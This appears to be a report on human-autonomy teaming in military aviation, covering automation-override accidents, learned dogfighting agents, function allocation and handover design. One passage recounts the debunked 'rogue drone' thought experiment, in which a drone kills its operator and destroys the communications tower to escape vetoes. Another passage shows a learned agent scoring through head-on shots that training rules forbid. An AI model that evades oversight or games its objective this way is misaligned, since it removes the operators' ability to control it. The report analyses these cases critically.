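The helicopter is fly-by-wire, so computers turn the pilot's movements into commands to the rotor. While the pilot overrode the flight director with large pedal inputs, those computers built up a nose-down bias. By the end of the turn, the bias was so large that pulling back on the cyclic (the stick that tilts the rotor) no longer raised the nose enough. Investigators named this the Command Model Attitude Bias Phenomenon. Switching off the flight director mode would have removed the bias. Canadian Aviator noted that the button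 for doing so was on the cyclic, but the pilot had no reason to think he needed to press it.

The pilot's goal had changed from flying at a steady speed to turning back towards the ship. He expressed the change only through the controls, and the software did not treat his inputs as a new goal. He presumably believed he had control for as long as he was using the controls, but the flight director's goal was still to hold the selected speed.

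According to the Canadian Armed Forces' *Flight Safety Investigation Report for Stalker 22 Accident* (2021), the mode display may not have drawn enough attention to the engaged flight director. Nobody mentioned the override, so the rest of the crew had no prompt to question it. No display could have shown the growing bias, because the manufacturer, the airworthiness authorities and the aircrew did not know that it could occur.

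Pilots commonly overrode the flight director in this way, and the manuals did not tell them to switch it off first. The board of inquiry, as quoted by Canadian Aviator, found that the designers "never intended" anyone to override it for extended periods and therefore never tested what would happen. The A300's override relied on the same assumption, and 26 years later it failed again. In both aircraft, the designers let the pilot override the automation, expected the override to be brief, and left the automation's goal unchanged during it.

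The remedy was disputed. Canadian Manufacturing's *Fix to software problem behind naval helicopter crash needed 'forthwith'* (2021) quotes Mary Cummings, an engineer at Duke University and former US Navy pilot, who wanted the software fixed at once and thought another fatal accident was very likely if it wasn't. The Canadian defence department replied in July 2021 that it was adding warnings and making pilots more aware of when the autopilot was on. It called the software change a very high priority but was still working with Sikorsky, the manufacturer, on how to avoid causing problems elsewhere in the system.

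That caution is reasonable for flight-critical code, but Cummings is more convincing about which change matters more. A pilot who has overridden the flight director many times without trouble may well do so again, even after seeing that it is engaged. The captain at Nagoya crashed even though he knew which mode he was in.

### Objectives that software has learned

An engineer can find an ordinary autopilot's target by reading its design. Software trained by reinforcement learning instead tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself towards whatever scores well. Its goal is in effect to maximise the score, even if the designers forgot to include something in it.

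The best-known military example comes from Air Combat Evolution, a programme that DARPA began in 2019 to study how far pilots would trust software in a dogfight. In August 2020 eight teams entered software agents in its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest of simulated gun fights between F-16s. The winning agent, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five rounds. It took many of its shots head-on, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the danger of collision.

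The agent also had exact data on its opponent's position, which no real sensor provides, so the 5–0 score is rather weak evidence of how it would perform in combat. The head-on shots are more instructive. The agent disobeyed no instruction in taking them. The simulation credited the damage, and a simulated collision could not kill anyone. The human pilot still followed the training rules he had absorbed over his career.

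The agent was not obviously wrong, either. The rules exist to keep pilots alive in training, and in a real fight a pilot might accept the risk. A squadron may therefore want the same software to behave differently in training and in war, and somebody has to tell the software which one it is in.

In the next stage, learned agents flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School operates from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Agents from the programme first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA announced the dogfights in April 2024. The two aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other, and the agents had to follow the same flight safety norms as human pilots. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, but DARPA reported that they did not have to during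 the dogfights.

Designers can give a learned agent such a norm in two broad ways. They can subtract points for breaking it during training, which discourages violations but doesn't prevent them. Or they can put a separate program between the agent and the controls to block any command that would, for example, reduce separation to less than 500 feet. The separate program works regardless of what the agent has learned, but it can only enforce rules that somebody can write as measurable limits, which excludes a rule like "don't fly so aggressively that the other pilot stops trusting you."

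DARPA's successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, moves from duels to fights among several aircraft beyond visual range, again with F-16s as test aircraft. The Air Force has a related project, VENOM, to fit F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida with autonomy software that a pilot on board can start and stop. The first of these aircraft arrived at Eglin in April 2024. Objectives are harder to write for larger fights. A duel can be scored on little more than who shot whom, but with four aircraft on a side, whoever writes the scoring must also decide how much risk to one aircraft is worth taking to protect another, which is normally a commander's decision.

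A widely repeated story about a "rogue drone" is not evidence on any of this. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites and a human operator could forbid a strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator because the operator's vetoes kept it from earning points. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Newspapers around the world reported this as a test the Air Force had run.

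Hamilton then told the Society that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. He added that it did not need to run one to see that the outcome was plausible. He may be right, but a thought experiment shows only that a badly written score could reward such behaviour. The head-on gun shots are a less dramatic but real case of the same problem.

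### Entering and confirming a goal

The most direct remedy is for the pilot to tell the software what she wants. The US Air Force report ranks methods of control by how much detail she must specify, from flying manually, to programming each step, to choosing a ready-made sequence from a "playbook", to stating a goal and leaving the method to the software. Endsley expects workload to fall as the pilot specifies less. However, the software then fills in more of the details itself, so it has to keep her better informed of what it is doing.

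An explicit entry leaves no doubt about what the pilot asked for and gives both parties a record to consult. But goals tend to change at busy moments, and a pilot in the middle of a tight turn won't stop to fill in a form. A more specific requirement from Nagoya is that one action should replace the old goal, and if the system cannot accept the new one, it should immediately report that and the reason.

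Endsley also advises designers to avoid adding modes and to make the ones they keep very noticeable. The Nagoya evidence favours having fewer modes. If there had been only one way to command a landing, the captain would not have needed to know that LAND was the only button that couldn't cancel a go-around.

A pilot's actions often reveal a new goal before she has time to enter it, and software can try to infer the goal from those actions. The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a 1990s programme that followed the Air force's Pilot's Associate, put such software in an Apache attack helicopter. Christopher Miller and Matthew Hannen describe the design in *The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate* (1999). Its crew intent estimator compared the two crew members' actions and the events around them with a library of known tasks. The system then rearranged the cockpit displays to suit the inferred task.

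Such an inference can be wrong, and a display that rearranges itself for the wrong task is worse than one that does not change. The designers therefore gave each pilot a row of four small buttons labeled with the inferred state of the mission and the most important current task of the pilot, the copilot and the associate. A pilot who disagreed with an entry could press its button and correct it.

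Miller and Hannen report that crews who flew the system in simulators generally found it useful. This is modest support, since a pilot can like a display even if its inferences are wrong, and a library of tasks will not contain a manoeuvre that nobody thought of. The buttons are still a good idea, regardless of how good the inferences are, because they let the pilot see and change an assumption about her goal that would otherwise be hidden.

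The Nagoya accident suggests what inferring the crew's intent might add. The wheels were down and the flaps were set for landing. The first officer pushed the control column forward for half a minute and tried the trim switch three times, but the engaged autopilots inhibited the switch. Software with even a crude model of the crew's intent could have detected that all this pointed to a landing rather than a go-around. It would not have been certain, because a pilot might push the nose down during a go-around to stay below other traffic, but it would have had enough evidence to ask the crew what they intended.

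Reading a goal back guards against a different error, in which one party misunderstands the other's message. Pilots already repeat air traffic control clearances for this reason. At Nagoya, the captain's "disengage it" could have meant the automatic throttle or go-around mode. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought he more likely meant the mode but could not be sure. When the captain later said that the aircraft was in go-around mode, the first officer answered "Yes, sir", which acknowledged the statement but did not show what he thought it required. The Commission's recommendations to the airline included standard terms for instructions, responses and confirmations.

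The software should read back its priorities as well as the goal, so the pilot knows which goals come first if it cannot meet them all. The pilot and the software can have the same list of goals but rank them differently, and the difference won't show until the goals conflict. The evidence for this remedy is an analogy with human crews, since neither accident tested a machine that read back its goals and priorities.

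### Who yields

Entry, inference and read-back can all fail, so the designer also needs a rule for when the pilot and software make opposing control inputs. After the Nagoya crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the autopilot disconnect whenever the pilot applies a specified input, regardless of altitude or mode. French regulators made Airbus's narrower modification mandatory in August 1994 and allowed 24 months for it, while the FAA gave American operators 60 days.

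The case for making the software yield is that the rule doesn't require the crew to diagnose the problem. Neither the A300 crew nor the Cyclone crew knew they were in conflict with the automation, so they could not have resolved it by discussion. The software can detect a sustained push on the controls even when the pilot has no idea why the aircraft feels wrong.

The objection is that the pilot may be mistaken, or may have knocked the controls by accident. Disconnecting the autopilot unintentionally close to the runway could be dangerous, which is presumably why Airbus's modification applied only above 400 feet. Automatic recovery from an imminent collision with the ground is the usual exception to the rule, because yielding to a disoriented pilot for a few seconds would defeat its purpose.

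Neither objection justifies what the A300 and the Cyclone did, which was to appear to yield while still pursuing the original goal. If the software yields, it should give up the goal as well as the control, tell the pilot it has done so, and leave no trim or bias that works against her. If it does not yield, the pilot should feel and hear that it is refusing her input. Yielding early also matters, because by the time the first officer at Nagoya disconnected the autopilots, the stabiliser had been near its limit for 13 seconds.

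### A new goal for the patrol

On the invented patrol, the pilot has checked the fuel gauge. It still read 2,400 pounds at 10:05, so it is stuck. She and the autonomy now agree that the uncrewed aircraft had 1,900 pounds at 10:00 and must leave the bridge at 10:45.

At 10:20 the pilot's orders change. A rescue helicopter will fly along the river at 10:40, and a missile launcher may be hidden in a wood two miles from the bridge. Finding the launcher now matters more than photographing the convoy. The uncrewed aircraft has 1,500 pounds of fuel left.

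The pilot's quickest move is to take control of the camera and point it at the wood. If she does only that, the autonomy's goal is still to watch the bridge, and the camera swings back whenever she lets go. She could instead select a mode called "area search". Suppose that this mode, unknown to her, takes the aircraft down to 3,000 feet for sharper pictures, while she wants it above 15,000 feet and out of the launcher's reach. If the designers also trained the search software to identify as many vehicles per minute as possible, it will tend to shift its search towards the road, which is full of trucks, and away from the wood, which may contain one well-hidden launcher.

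A better design would handle the change as follows. When the pilot moves the camera, the autonomy releases it to her completely and shows that nobody is watching the bridge. When she returns to the wood a second time, the software displays its guess, that the new goal is to search the wood, and asks her to accept or correct it. She accepts, and adds the minimum height and the deadline of 10:40. A fixed boundary around the wood keeps the search software off the road, whatever its training rewards. (A designer with more time would change the training.)

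The autonomy then reads back the whole order. It will search the wood until 10:40, return to the bridge if it finds nothing, stay above 15,000 feet throughout, and leave at 10:45 so it lands with 400 pounds of fuel.

She asked for every item, but hearing them together makes her think of a case she had not considered. If the helicopter is five minutes late, the uncrewed aircraft will leave just as the helicopter arrives. Staying until 10:50 would burn another 100 pounds of fuel and mean landing with 300. The software can calculate those figures, but it cannot determine whether a rescue crew's safety is worth a quarter of the fuel reserve. With her commander's agreement, the pilot ranks the helicopter above the reserve, up to that limit. The autonomy reads back the new ranking and its effect: stay until 10:50 if the helicopter is late, and land with 300 pounds.

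## Deciding who performs each function and changing it in flight

Once the pilot and the autonomy have confirmed a goal, they have to divide the work of reaching it, and on many missions that division will change during the flight. Before the flight, the designer decides which functions may pass between them. In the air, either the pilot or the software has to start each change, and both need a way to hand over the function without leaving it unperformed.

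### Which functions may move

In *Requirements for effective function allocation* (2014), Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, aerospace engineers at Georgia Tech, give five requirements that any division of work between people and machines should meet. They do not look for the best division. The table restates each requirement and gives one way the invented patrol could fail it.

| Requirement | How the patrol could fail it |
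|---|---|
| Each party can perform every function assigned to it | The software must find a launcher under trees but has learned only from pictures of launchers in the open |
| Each party can perform all its functions together | The pilot must check pictures and deal with an unknown aircraft at the same time |
| The division needs only a reasonable amount of coordination | The pilot must approve every camera movement, which takes longer than moving the camera herself |
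| The division suits the timing and interdependence of the work | The autonomy turns the aircraft just as the pilot zooms in on a shape |
| Somebody chose the division deliberately, early in the design | The pilot answers the uncrewed aircraft's radio calls because nobody considered who should |

Designers have often stopped at the first requirement. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better and what machines do better, and engineers have used such lists ever since to assign functions one at a time. Other designers automate whatever the technology can handle and give the pilot the rest.

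Routine functions with clear conditions are the easiest to automate. The pilot is therefore left to monitor the automation, which people do badly, and to take over in conditions that nobody could specify. Feigh and Pritchett add that the functions left to the pilot may not fit together. If her functions draw on the same information, she can look it up once and use it for several of them. If they serve one purpose, she can sensibly postpone some when she is short of time. She can do neither with a disjointed set of functions, and in the US Air Force report Endsley warns against leaving her with one.

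Suppose the uncrewed aircraft's software could do everything except talk to air traffic control, approve changes of height and recognise unusual vehicles. A pilot given those three jobs would have to follow the radio, the terrain and the wood at once. It would be better to put her in charge of finding out what is in the wood and leave height to the software, even if it judges height slightly less well than she does.

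When software has authority over a function, a person remains responsible for the outcome, because software cannot be held accountable for a bad result. That person has to monitor the software, and an allocation of functions that leaves out this monitoring understates the pilot's workload. The allocation can also hide the links between functions. A pilot who flies by hand with the automatic throttle engaged seems to have handed over only the control of speed, but thrust also affects the aircraft's pitch, as it did at Nagoya, and she has to correct for it.

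Part of a function can be reassigned without the rest. In *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues divide the job of keeping aircraft apart into acquiring information, assessing its impact, planning a solution and carrying it out, so that each step can be assigned to a different party. On the patrol, the autonomy could take the pictures while the pilot judges what they show.

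A reasonable rule is that a function may move between pilot and machine if both can perform it, both can get the necessary information in time, and a short interruption does no harm. Checking pictures meets these conditions. Flying the uncrewed aircraft by hand from the jet probably does not, because Endsley notes that the delay in a remote control loop can be two seconds or more. As a matter of policy, the decision to use a weapon stays with a person, regardless of what the software can do.

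### What the experiments on levels found

Researchers have run experiments since about 1990 on how much of a function to automate, though MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* describes a generation of automation research as forgotten. In an experiment that Endsley and Kiris published in 1995, people made navigation decisions using an expert system, software that applies rules taken from human experts. Its role ranged from giving advice to making the decision. When the system failed, people who had worked with more automation took longer to decide. They had perceived the data about as well as the others but understood it less well.

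In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), thirty people ran a simulated control task in which the automation failed several times. They performed best when the software carried out the actions, but they also found it harder to recover from a failure. When the software chose among the options, they had higher situation awareness and a lower workload. These results fit poorly with Endsley's advice in the US Air Force report to favor software that gathers information or carries out tasks over software that makes decisions.

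The level of automation can also interact with how long the automation is on. A thesis, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, and a 2004 paper by Kaber and Endsley both examine this interaction. In the 2004 experiment, people controlled a simulated process while monitoring a gauge, and the control task switched between manual and automated periods. The level mainly affected their awareness and their performance on the control task, while the proportion of automated time mainly affected how well they watched the gauge. Intermediate levels gave the highest awareness but not the best performance. Combining the best level with the best schedule did not produce the best combination overall.

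Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, then correlated this ranking with the results. A correlation of +1 means a result always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
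| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. Onnasch and colleagues found it strongest in six experiments comparing software that analyses information with software that also selects an action. There, the correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. They concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

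The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both. The direction of the effect is plausible, since a person who has stopped choosing actions is out of practice, but two experiments from one group cannot establish a general boundary.

Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. More automation helped airline pilots in one of the four, hurt military personnel routing uncrewed aircraft in another, and made no measurable difference to routine performance in the other two. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator, automating more of the procedures left performance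 unchanged and improved situation awareness.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied to a later version of this critique in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. As their title indicates, they think such results show no effect of the degree of automation (DOA) but do not properly test the trade-off.

They have a point. The trade-off concerns what happens after automation fails, and only one of the five experiments without students, a study of air traffic controllers, reported performance after a failure. It found no effect. A single null result does not refute the lumberjack effect, but the student experiments are a poor guide to how a trained fighter pilot will cope. Nobody can yet use these correlations to choose the right level of automation for a cockpit function. They do give designers reason to be suspicious of software that selects actions, and to test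 how real pilots respond when it fails in a simulator.

### Whether levels are the right frame

The Defense Science Board objected in 2012 that levels of autonomy focus attention on the computer. Sidney Dekker and David Woods had made a deeper objection ten years earlier. They argued that lists of what people do better and what machines do better assume that a designer can replace a person with a machine at one function without changing the rest of the work. In practice automation changes the work, so they wanted designers to ask how people and machines will work together. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, which Woods later wrote with Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, discusses the Board's report and includes levels of autonomy among the myths.

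Some practitioners have tried numbered levels of automation and given them up. Jamieson and Skraaning cite an FAA working group that found several airlines had begun with rigid levels for their crews. The airlines dropped them after finding that pilots combine the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle in ways that do not form a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect from Schlumberger asked whether anybody found levels useful, and nobody did.

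David Kaber, whose defence of levels Jamieson and Skraaning were answering, responded to such doubts by saying that levels are handy and that researchers have nothing better to offer designers. He also acknowledged some of the criticisms, including, according to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley treats the level as only one of the choices, along with which function to automate and when.

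Endsley's narrower use of levels withstands most of the criticism. Levels are convenient for recording how much authority the software has over one function at one moment, but they are bad for predicting how the pilot will behave. As Feigh and Pritchett point out, software that only recommends an action may in effect command it if the pilot is too busy to judge the recommendation, while a pilot who constantly overrides highly automated software is doing the work herself.

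### When a pilot should hand a function over

In the US Air Force report, Endsley names five factors that make a pilot more willing to use autonomy and to use more of it.

- Trust: she expects the autonomy to succeed at this task in the present situation.
- Verification: she can check its performance while it works.
- Risk: a failure would do little harm, or she can limit the harm, for instance by confining the software to a small area.
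- Need: the task calls for something that only the autonomy offers, such as very fast reactions.
- Partnership: the autonomy is easy to work with, and she can understand it and predict what it will do.

A pilot's willingness to use the autonomy is a poor guide to assigning functions if it does not match what the software can do. Endsley calls for calibrated trust, meaning the pilot relies on the autonomy for a given task about as much as its performance at that task warrants. She becomes complacent if she trusts it too much and wastes a useful system if she trusts it too little. A recent failure can quickly destroy trust, which is slow to return. Her workload and her confidence in her own ability also affect how much she relies on the software, although neither shows how well it performs.

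On the patrol, the autonomy correctly discounted the fuel gauge reading, so the pilot has a good reason to trust its fuel estimates more than she did at 10:00. She has no new reason to trust its recognition of launchers, which relies on different software and data. A designer can help by showing the autonomy's record on each task separately, since a single reliability figure could lead her to trust its image recognition more because its fuel estimates were good.

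The factors can also conflict. When a missile is approaching, the pilot badly needs fast software but has no time to verify what it does. She has to verify the software beforehand, in training and tests, and decide before take-off whether it may act.

### Whether the pilot or the software starts the change

*What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected harms to designers who fix its type and level in advance. *Triggering Dynamic Function Allocation* (Hancock and Scallen, 1997) addresses what should trigger a change in the allocation of functions during flight. The pilot makes this change in adaptable automation, while the system makes it in adaptive automation, for example when the pilot's workload rises or performance drops.

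Gloria Calhoun, who has studied control stations for uncrewed aircraft at the Air Force Research Laboratory, favours adaptable automation. A pilot who delegates a function knows she has done so, stays engaged with it and cannot be surprised by the change. Endsley likewise wants the pilot to decide in most cases. Feigh and Pritchett add that every change the system initiates makes the pilot's working environment less predictable.

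The drawback is that delegating takes time, and the pilot has the least time when she most needs help. A system that automatically takes over the radio when she is overloaded requires no action from her. But if it misjudges her workload, she has to work out what it has done and undo it when she is busiest.

The UK's Cognitive Cockpit, a research programme for fast jets around 2000, offered a compromise called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks, which let the pilot agree in advance how much authority the computer would have over each task.

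| Level | Name | What the computer may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing; the pilot performs the task |
| 1 | At call | Advise when the pilot asks |
| 2 | Advisory | Advise without being asked |
| 3 | In support | Advise, and act if the pilot authorises it |
| 4 | Direct support | Act unless the pilot revokes its authority |
| 5 | Automatic | Act, while the pilot can only interrupt |

This resembles the ladders that the Defense Science Board disliked, but here the levels define permissions rather than predict performance. The pilot sets the limits when she has time to think, and the computer can then adapt within them. The important boundary is between levels 3 and 4, where the computer stops needing her approval to act and instead acts unless she objects.

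Researchers at the Bundeswehr University Munich have built workload-adaptive associates, software assistants that step in when a crew is overloaded, and tested them in simulators with military helicopter crews. The software estimates workload largely from the crew's activity, using their control inputs and where they look. It first draws attention to a neglected task, then simplifies the task if that is not enough, and takes it over only as a last resort. If the estimate is wrong at the first stage, the crew gets an unnecessary prompt, which is much less serious than an unnecessary takeover.

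Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, tested an AI that offered to take over height and heading but let the pilot accept or reject each offer. Participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter through a mission with several ground targets, a refuelling and air defences to avoid. They flew without assistance, with an autopilot that they could switch on, and with the AI. Average performance scores were 64 per cent without assistance, 81 per cent with the autopilot and 89 per cent with the AI. Average workload, on a scale of 20, fell from 14.4 without assistance to 13.4 with the autopilot and 12.6 with the AI.

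This pilot study was apparently tiny. The averages are consistent with eight flights in each condition, which could be four people flying each condition twice. If so, participants missed three of 24 targets with the autopilot and two with the AI. The AI could also steer to the next objective, which the autopilot could not, so the comparison does not show whether offering a takeover is better than waiting for the pilot to ask. The results cover only an AI that worked, and nobody has yet reported how these participants would cope if it failed after they accepted its offer.

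### Reading the pilot's state

An adaptive system needs evidence that the pilot needs help. Endsley suggests in the US Air Force report that lightweight physiological sensors could help software to act when the pilot cannot respond. Such sensors can record heart rate, breathing, eye movements, electrical activity in the brain and blood oxygen near the brain's surface. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combines physiological and behavioural data to classify workload and uses the result to trigger assistance.

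It is harder to say whether sensors can detect lost situation awareness. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley (Tristan Endsley, of the Draper laboratory) and Clark (2025) tested this on 31 people, seven of whom had flown aircraft. Each participant wore six kinds of sensor during a 24-minute simulation that combined a tracking task, fuel management, radio calls and instrument monitoring. The experimenters stopped the simulation twelve times, blanked the screens and asked 18 yes-or-no questions about what was happening and what would happen next. They then tried to predict the scores from the sensor data.

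They tested the model's predictions on data it had not seen, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The model scored 0.36 for overall awareness, 0.26 for projection, 0.14 for perception and 0.00 for comprehension. Models built on shuffled data did worse, so the result is real, but a score of 0.36 means the typical error is only a fifth smaller than when guessing the average. The comprehension score is especially discouraging because Endsley and Kiris found that comprehension was the part of awareness that automation impaired.

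Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms if the condition it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose a pilot is overloaded for three minutes in an hour and a detector judges each minute correctly 90 per cent of the time. It would catch most of the three overloaded minutes, but it would also flag nearly six of the other 57. About two alarms in three would be false, and a system that took a function away from the pilot at every alarm would soon annoy her.

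Even when a system correctly detects that a pilot's awareness is low, the right response depends on the circumstances. She needs more work if her awareness is low because the software has been doing too much, but less if it is so low that she is about to make a serious mistake. Smith and colleagues recognise this and suggest that a system needs to distinguish at least low, medium and high awareness, but their model is not accurate enough to do so. For now, sensors of this kind can reasonably prompt an offer of help, but they should not trigger a takeover by themselves.

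### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The F-16's Auto-GCAS takes control without measuring the pilot's state. It uses the aircraft's position and a digital terrain map to check the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. It takes over only when waiting any longer would bring that path closer to the ground than a set margin.

An attentive pilot would normally have pulled up before then. If she has not, she may be unconscious, disoriented or busy with something else. The system does not need to determine which, because the recovery is the same in each case. The pilot can override the recovery. If she is still unconscious afterwards, the system keeps monitoring and can recover the aircraft again.

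The collision avoidance system's developers ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The first two take priority because a recovery at the wrong moment could put an F-16 in the path of another aircraft in its formation, and pilots who are flying low on purpose will switch the system off and lose its protection if it keeps interrupting them.

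A nuisance activation is a recovery that the pilot did not need. Older systems, which only warned of the ground, could hardly avoid unneeded warnings. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to hear it, understand it and react, and at that point a pilot who is flying low deliberately may be about to pull up anyway. Automatic recovery does not have to allow for the pilot's reaction time, so it can wait until almost every competent pilot would already have pulled up. Waiting reduces nuisance activations, but if the system waits too long, a small error in the map or the aircraft's position could be fatal.

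The Air Force began fielding the system on F-16s in 2014, and Lockheed Martin, which builds the aircraft, has since credited it with saving more than ten pilots. In one 2016 case, a student over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled his aircraft out of a steep dive while his instructor was radioing him to recover. These saves in real flights are stronger evidence than a simulator score, but they support automatic takeover only for emergencies as clear as this one. Time to impact is easy to calculate from position and speed, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate when a pilot has lost track of a radar picture.

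### Offering, accepting and confirming

Most handovers are less urgent and leave time for an exchange. Human crews already have a standard one for the flight controls. One pilot says that the other has the controls, the other confirms it, and the first repeats the confirmation, so the two never both think the other is flying.

A handover between pilot and autonomy needs the same sequence, with more information in the offer. The offer should specify the function, the reason for transferring it, how much of the work is done and when the offer expires. The receiver accepts, takes over and confirms. The original owner keeps the function until the receiver confirms. The confirmation should also update the displayed allocation, so that the pilot can check later who has each function.

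A pilot who receives a function has to notice the offer, understand the situation and then do the work. If these steps take longer than the time available, the offer has come too late, even if she accepts it at once. Software that can predict when it will reach the limit of its ability should therefore make its offer early. For example, a navigation program that predicts it will lose track of the aircraft's position in ten minutes can offer navigation to the pilot now, while she has time to study the map.

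Returning from automation to manual control is especially awkward. Ballas (1992) describes a pilot with two tasks whose system takes over one when the other becomes difficult and returns it when the difficulty passes. The task has changed in the meantime, and Ballas studied how to design the display so that the pilot can resume it smoothly. An adaptive system must also wait before returning a task. Taking over the task lowers the pilot's workload, so a system that responded only to workload would immediately give it back.

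If the pilot ignores an optional offer to transfer a function, the allocation stays as it was. Some handovers are unavoidable because the current owner can no longer perform the function. In case nobody accepts one of these, the designer has to provide a third option that the software can carry out without anybody's agreement, such as climbing to a safe height and circling.

At level 4 in the British scheme, the pilot's silence counts as consent. Silence should count only if the pilot has authorised that rule in advance and a mistake would be easy to reverse. Level 4 might suit sorting pictures or tuning a radio, but it would be reckless for lowering the minimum height over a missile launcher, where a pilot who does not answer may not have heard.

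### Twelve pictures of a wood

By 10:22 on the patrol, the uncrewed aircraft has photographed the whole wood in twelve pictures. The pilot is checking them herself because she does not trust the software to recognise a launcher under trees. She needs a minute and a half for each picture, so she will finish at 10:40, when the rescue helicopter is due.

By 10:28 she has checked four. The other eight will take twelve minutes, which is all the time she has. Then an unknown aircraft appears on the jet's radar, and dealing with it will take her about six minutes, leaving about six for the remaining eight checks.

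The autonomy can calculate the shortfall from the deadline, her pace so far and the jet's radar picture, without measuring her heartbeat. It can check a picture in one minute, though less reliably than she can. It offers to start on the remaining eight at 10:29 unless she refuses. She is busy with the radar and does not answer. Before take-off she authorised the software to check pictures on these terms because she can always look at them again. It therefore confirms on her display that it has taken over, and begins.

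At 10:34 the unknown aircraft turns out to be friendly, and she asks for the pictures back. The autonomy stops and reports that it has checked five: four look clear, and one shows a shape it cannot identify. Three remain unchecked. She confirms that she has the task and opens the doubtful picture first. She takes a minute and a half to identify the shape as a timber trailer. The three unchecked pictures take another four and a half minutes, so she finishes at 10:40.

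If the offer had stayed open for two minutes instead of one, the autonomy would have checked only four pictures, and she would probably have run out of time. But the shorter wait also gave her less chance to refuse. As the helicopter approaches, she tells its crew that she has found no launcher, but that a third of the wood has been checked only by software.

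## Communicating decisions between pilot and autonomy

When a function passes between the pilot and the autonomy, the decisions that go with it pass too. On the patrol, the autonomy chooses the uncrewed aircraft's route while the pilot decides what to tell the helicopter, and a decision by either can disrupt the other's work. Neither can watch the other decide, so each has to report its decisions.

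### What to report, and when

The pilot and the autonomy should report their strategies, plans and actions to each other. A strategy is a general approach, such as searching the most likely hiding places first. A plan sets out steps and times, and an action is a single step, such as a left turn. Endsley's display guidelines in the US Air Force report add confidence to this list, meaning how much the pilot should rely on the autonomy's data and algorithms.

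The pilot and the autonomy can agree on a strategy before take-off, because it may hold for the whole flight. Plans can change every few minutes and actions every few seconds, so reporting all of them would make the important ones easy to miss. A workable rule is to report a decision if it changes what the other party should do, and early enough for the other to adjust.

Suppose it is now 10:41 on the patrol, and the uncrewed aircraft is flying back from the wood to the bridge. Its receiver picks up a four-second radar signal resembling that of the launcher the pilot has been looking for. The signal comes from the direction of a quarry one minute's flight away, which the rescue helicopter will pass at 10:44. The autonomy works out a new plan to photograph the quarry instead of the bridge, but it has to ask the pilot because the quarry lies outside the area she ordered it to search.

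If the pilot agrees at once, a picture arrives at 10:42. She needs a minute and a half to check it, which leaves thirty seconds before the helicopter reaches the quarry. If she first spends a minute reading the request, the helicopter passes the quarry before she has finished checking the picture. The autonomy should therefore send the request first and the supporting detail after it.

Communication has drawbacks even when every message is useful. Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker (2023), in *Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats*, used workshops with military officers to rate three ways of organising an F-35 and an uncrewed wingman. With levels of automation, people settle the division of work in advance. With mixed initiative, each party contributes what it does best at the time. With coactive design, each party continually shows the other its status and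 intentions.

Against a simple air defence, they rated the effort required as medium for levels of automation and high for the other two. Against a complex one, levels of automation required a lot of effort because somebody had to specify in detail what to delegate, and coactive design required the least. These are preliminary judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that constant reporting is worth the effort mainly when the situation is too complicated to plan for.

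### One message at three levels

Researchers often use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory to decide what a message should contain. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines transparency as an interface's ability to help a person understand an intelligent agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. An agent is software that pursues goals with some independence, such as the autonomy. The model's three levels come from Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection, but they apply to the agent instead of the whole situation.

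| Level | What the pilot learns | The message at 10:41 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goal and proposed action | Request to photograph the quarry at 10:42 instead of returning to the bridge. Leaving for home at 10:45. |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the constraints it considered | Four-second radar signal from the direction of the quarry, similar to the launcher's. Helicopter passes at 10:44. Finding the launcher ranks above the convoy. Height stays above 15,000 feet. |
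| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | 60 per cent chance that the signal came from a launcher. Pictures will show one in the open but could miss one under cover. Nobody will be watching the bridge. |

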